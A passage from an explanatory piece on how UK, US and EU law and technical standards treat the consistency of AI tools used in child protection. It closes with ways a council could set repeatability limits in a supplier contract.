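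Social workers have little else that binds them specifically on AI, because the government's 2026 guidance on AI in social care is non-statutory.

### Federal rules in the United States

American states run their own child protection services, but the federal government shares the cost of a state's case database if it meets the regulations for Comprehensive Child Welfare Information Systems. Under these regulations, data must be complete, timely and accurate, and staff must collect it "consistently and uniformly". The state must review the quality of its data every two years.

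The regulations also forbid data that a system creates by default or assigns inappropriately. This 2016 rule wasn't written with language models in mind, but it fits them well. If a tool filled an empty field with "no concerns" because the social worker hadn't mentioned any, the state would have a problem under this rule even if the family was safe.

Under another federal rule, a state can claim federal foster care money for a child it has removed from home only if a judge finds that staying there would be contrary to the child's welfare. The court order must document this finding explicitly and for that particular case. A risk score alone wouldn't meet this requirement, and neither would a standard paragraph that a model inserted in every order.

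A presidential order of November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, directs the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI. Its stated purposes include recruiting foster carers, matching them with children and directing federal money to where it works best. These tasks differ from deciding whether to investigate a family, but a matching tool that gave a different answer on each run could still send a child to the wrong home.

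### No required level of repeatability

None of these laws specifies how often a tool must give the same answer to the same case. Article 15 of the EU Act comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Suppliers must declare their systems' accuracy figures, but the article sets no minimum.

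A tool could arguably meet that requirement and still treat individual families arbitrarily. In the earlier example of 200 referrals, each run escalated 20, but the second run did not escalate 8 of the families that the first had. If both runs made the same number of errors, their accuracy would be identical. A supplier could call this consistent performance, and the 8 families would have little basis in the wording of Article 15 to dispute it.

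The American rule on uniform data governs what goes into the database, so it doesn't settle the matter either. In the United Kingdom, the ICO lists more consistent decisions among the benefits of automation, but the test for an automated decision doesn't include checking whether decisions are in fact more consistent. General public law is of limited help, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018) that equal treatment is not a separate principle of administrative law. A family can still argue that an unexplained difference was irrational, but it would first have to know that another family, or another run of the model, got a different result.

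The best-known general standards don't set a required level of consistency. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies and processes. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, lists reliability as a goal but is voluntary and leaves the acceptable level to the user. ISO 5725 explains how to calculate the repeatability of a measurement method, mainly for laboratories, but doesn't set a pass mark for child protection tools. European standards bodies are drafting detailed standards for the AI Act, and the wait for them was one reason the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

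American purchasing rules leave the same gap. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't prescribe a flip rate or bind the state and county agencies that investigate families.

There are reasons to hesitate before setting a single legal limit on inconsistency. A limit of 1% would be far too lax for a case such as a baby with unexplained fractures, and perhaps impossible to meet on referrals where experienced practitioners disagree. No law requires two social workers to agree at any particular rate, so a strict limit could also exclude a tool that is more consistent than the people it assists.

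A council can set its own limits in the contract. It might require 30 runs on each of 300 referrals that the supplier hasn't seen, which is 9,000 runs for each version of the model, with separate results for clear and borderline cases. It might also reject the tool if any run closes a referral that experienced staff agree is dangerous.
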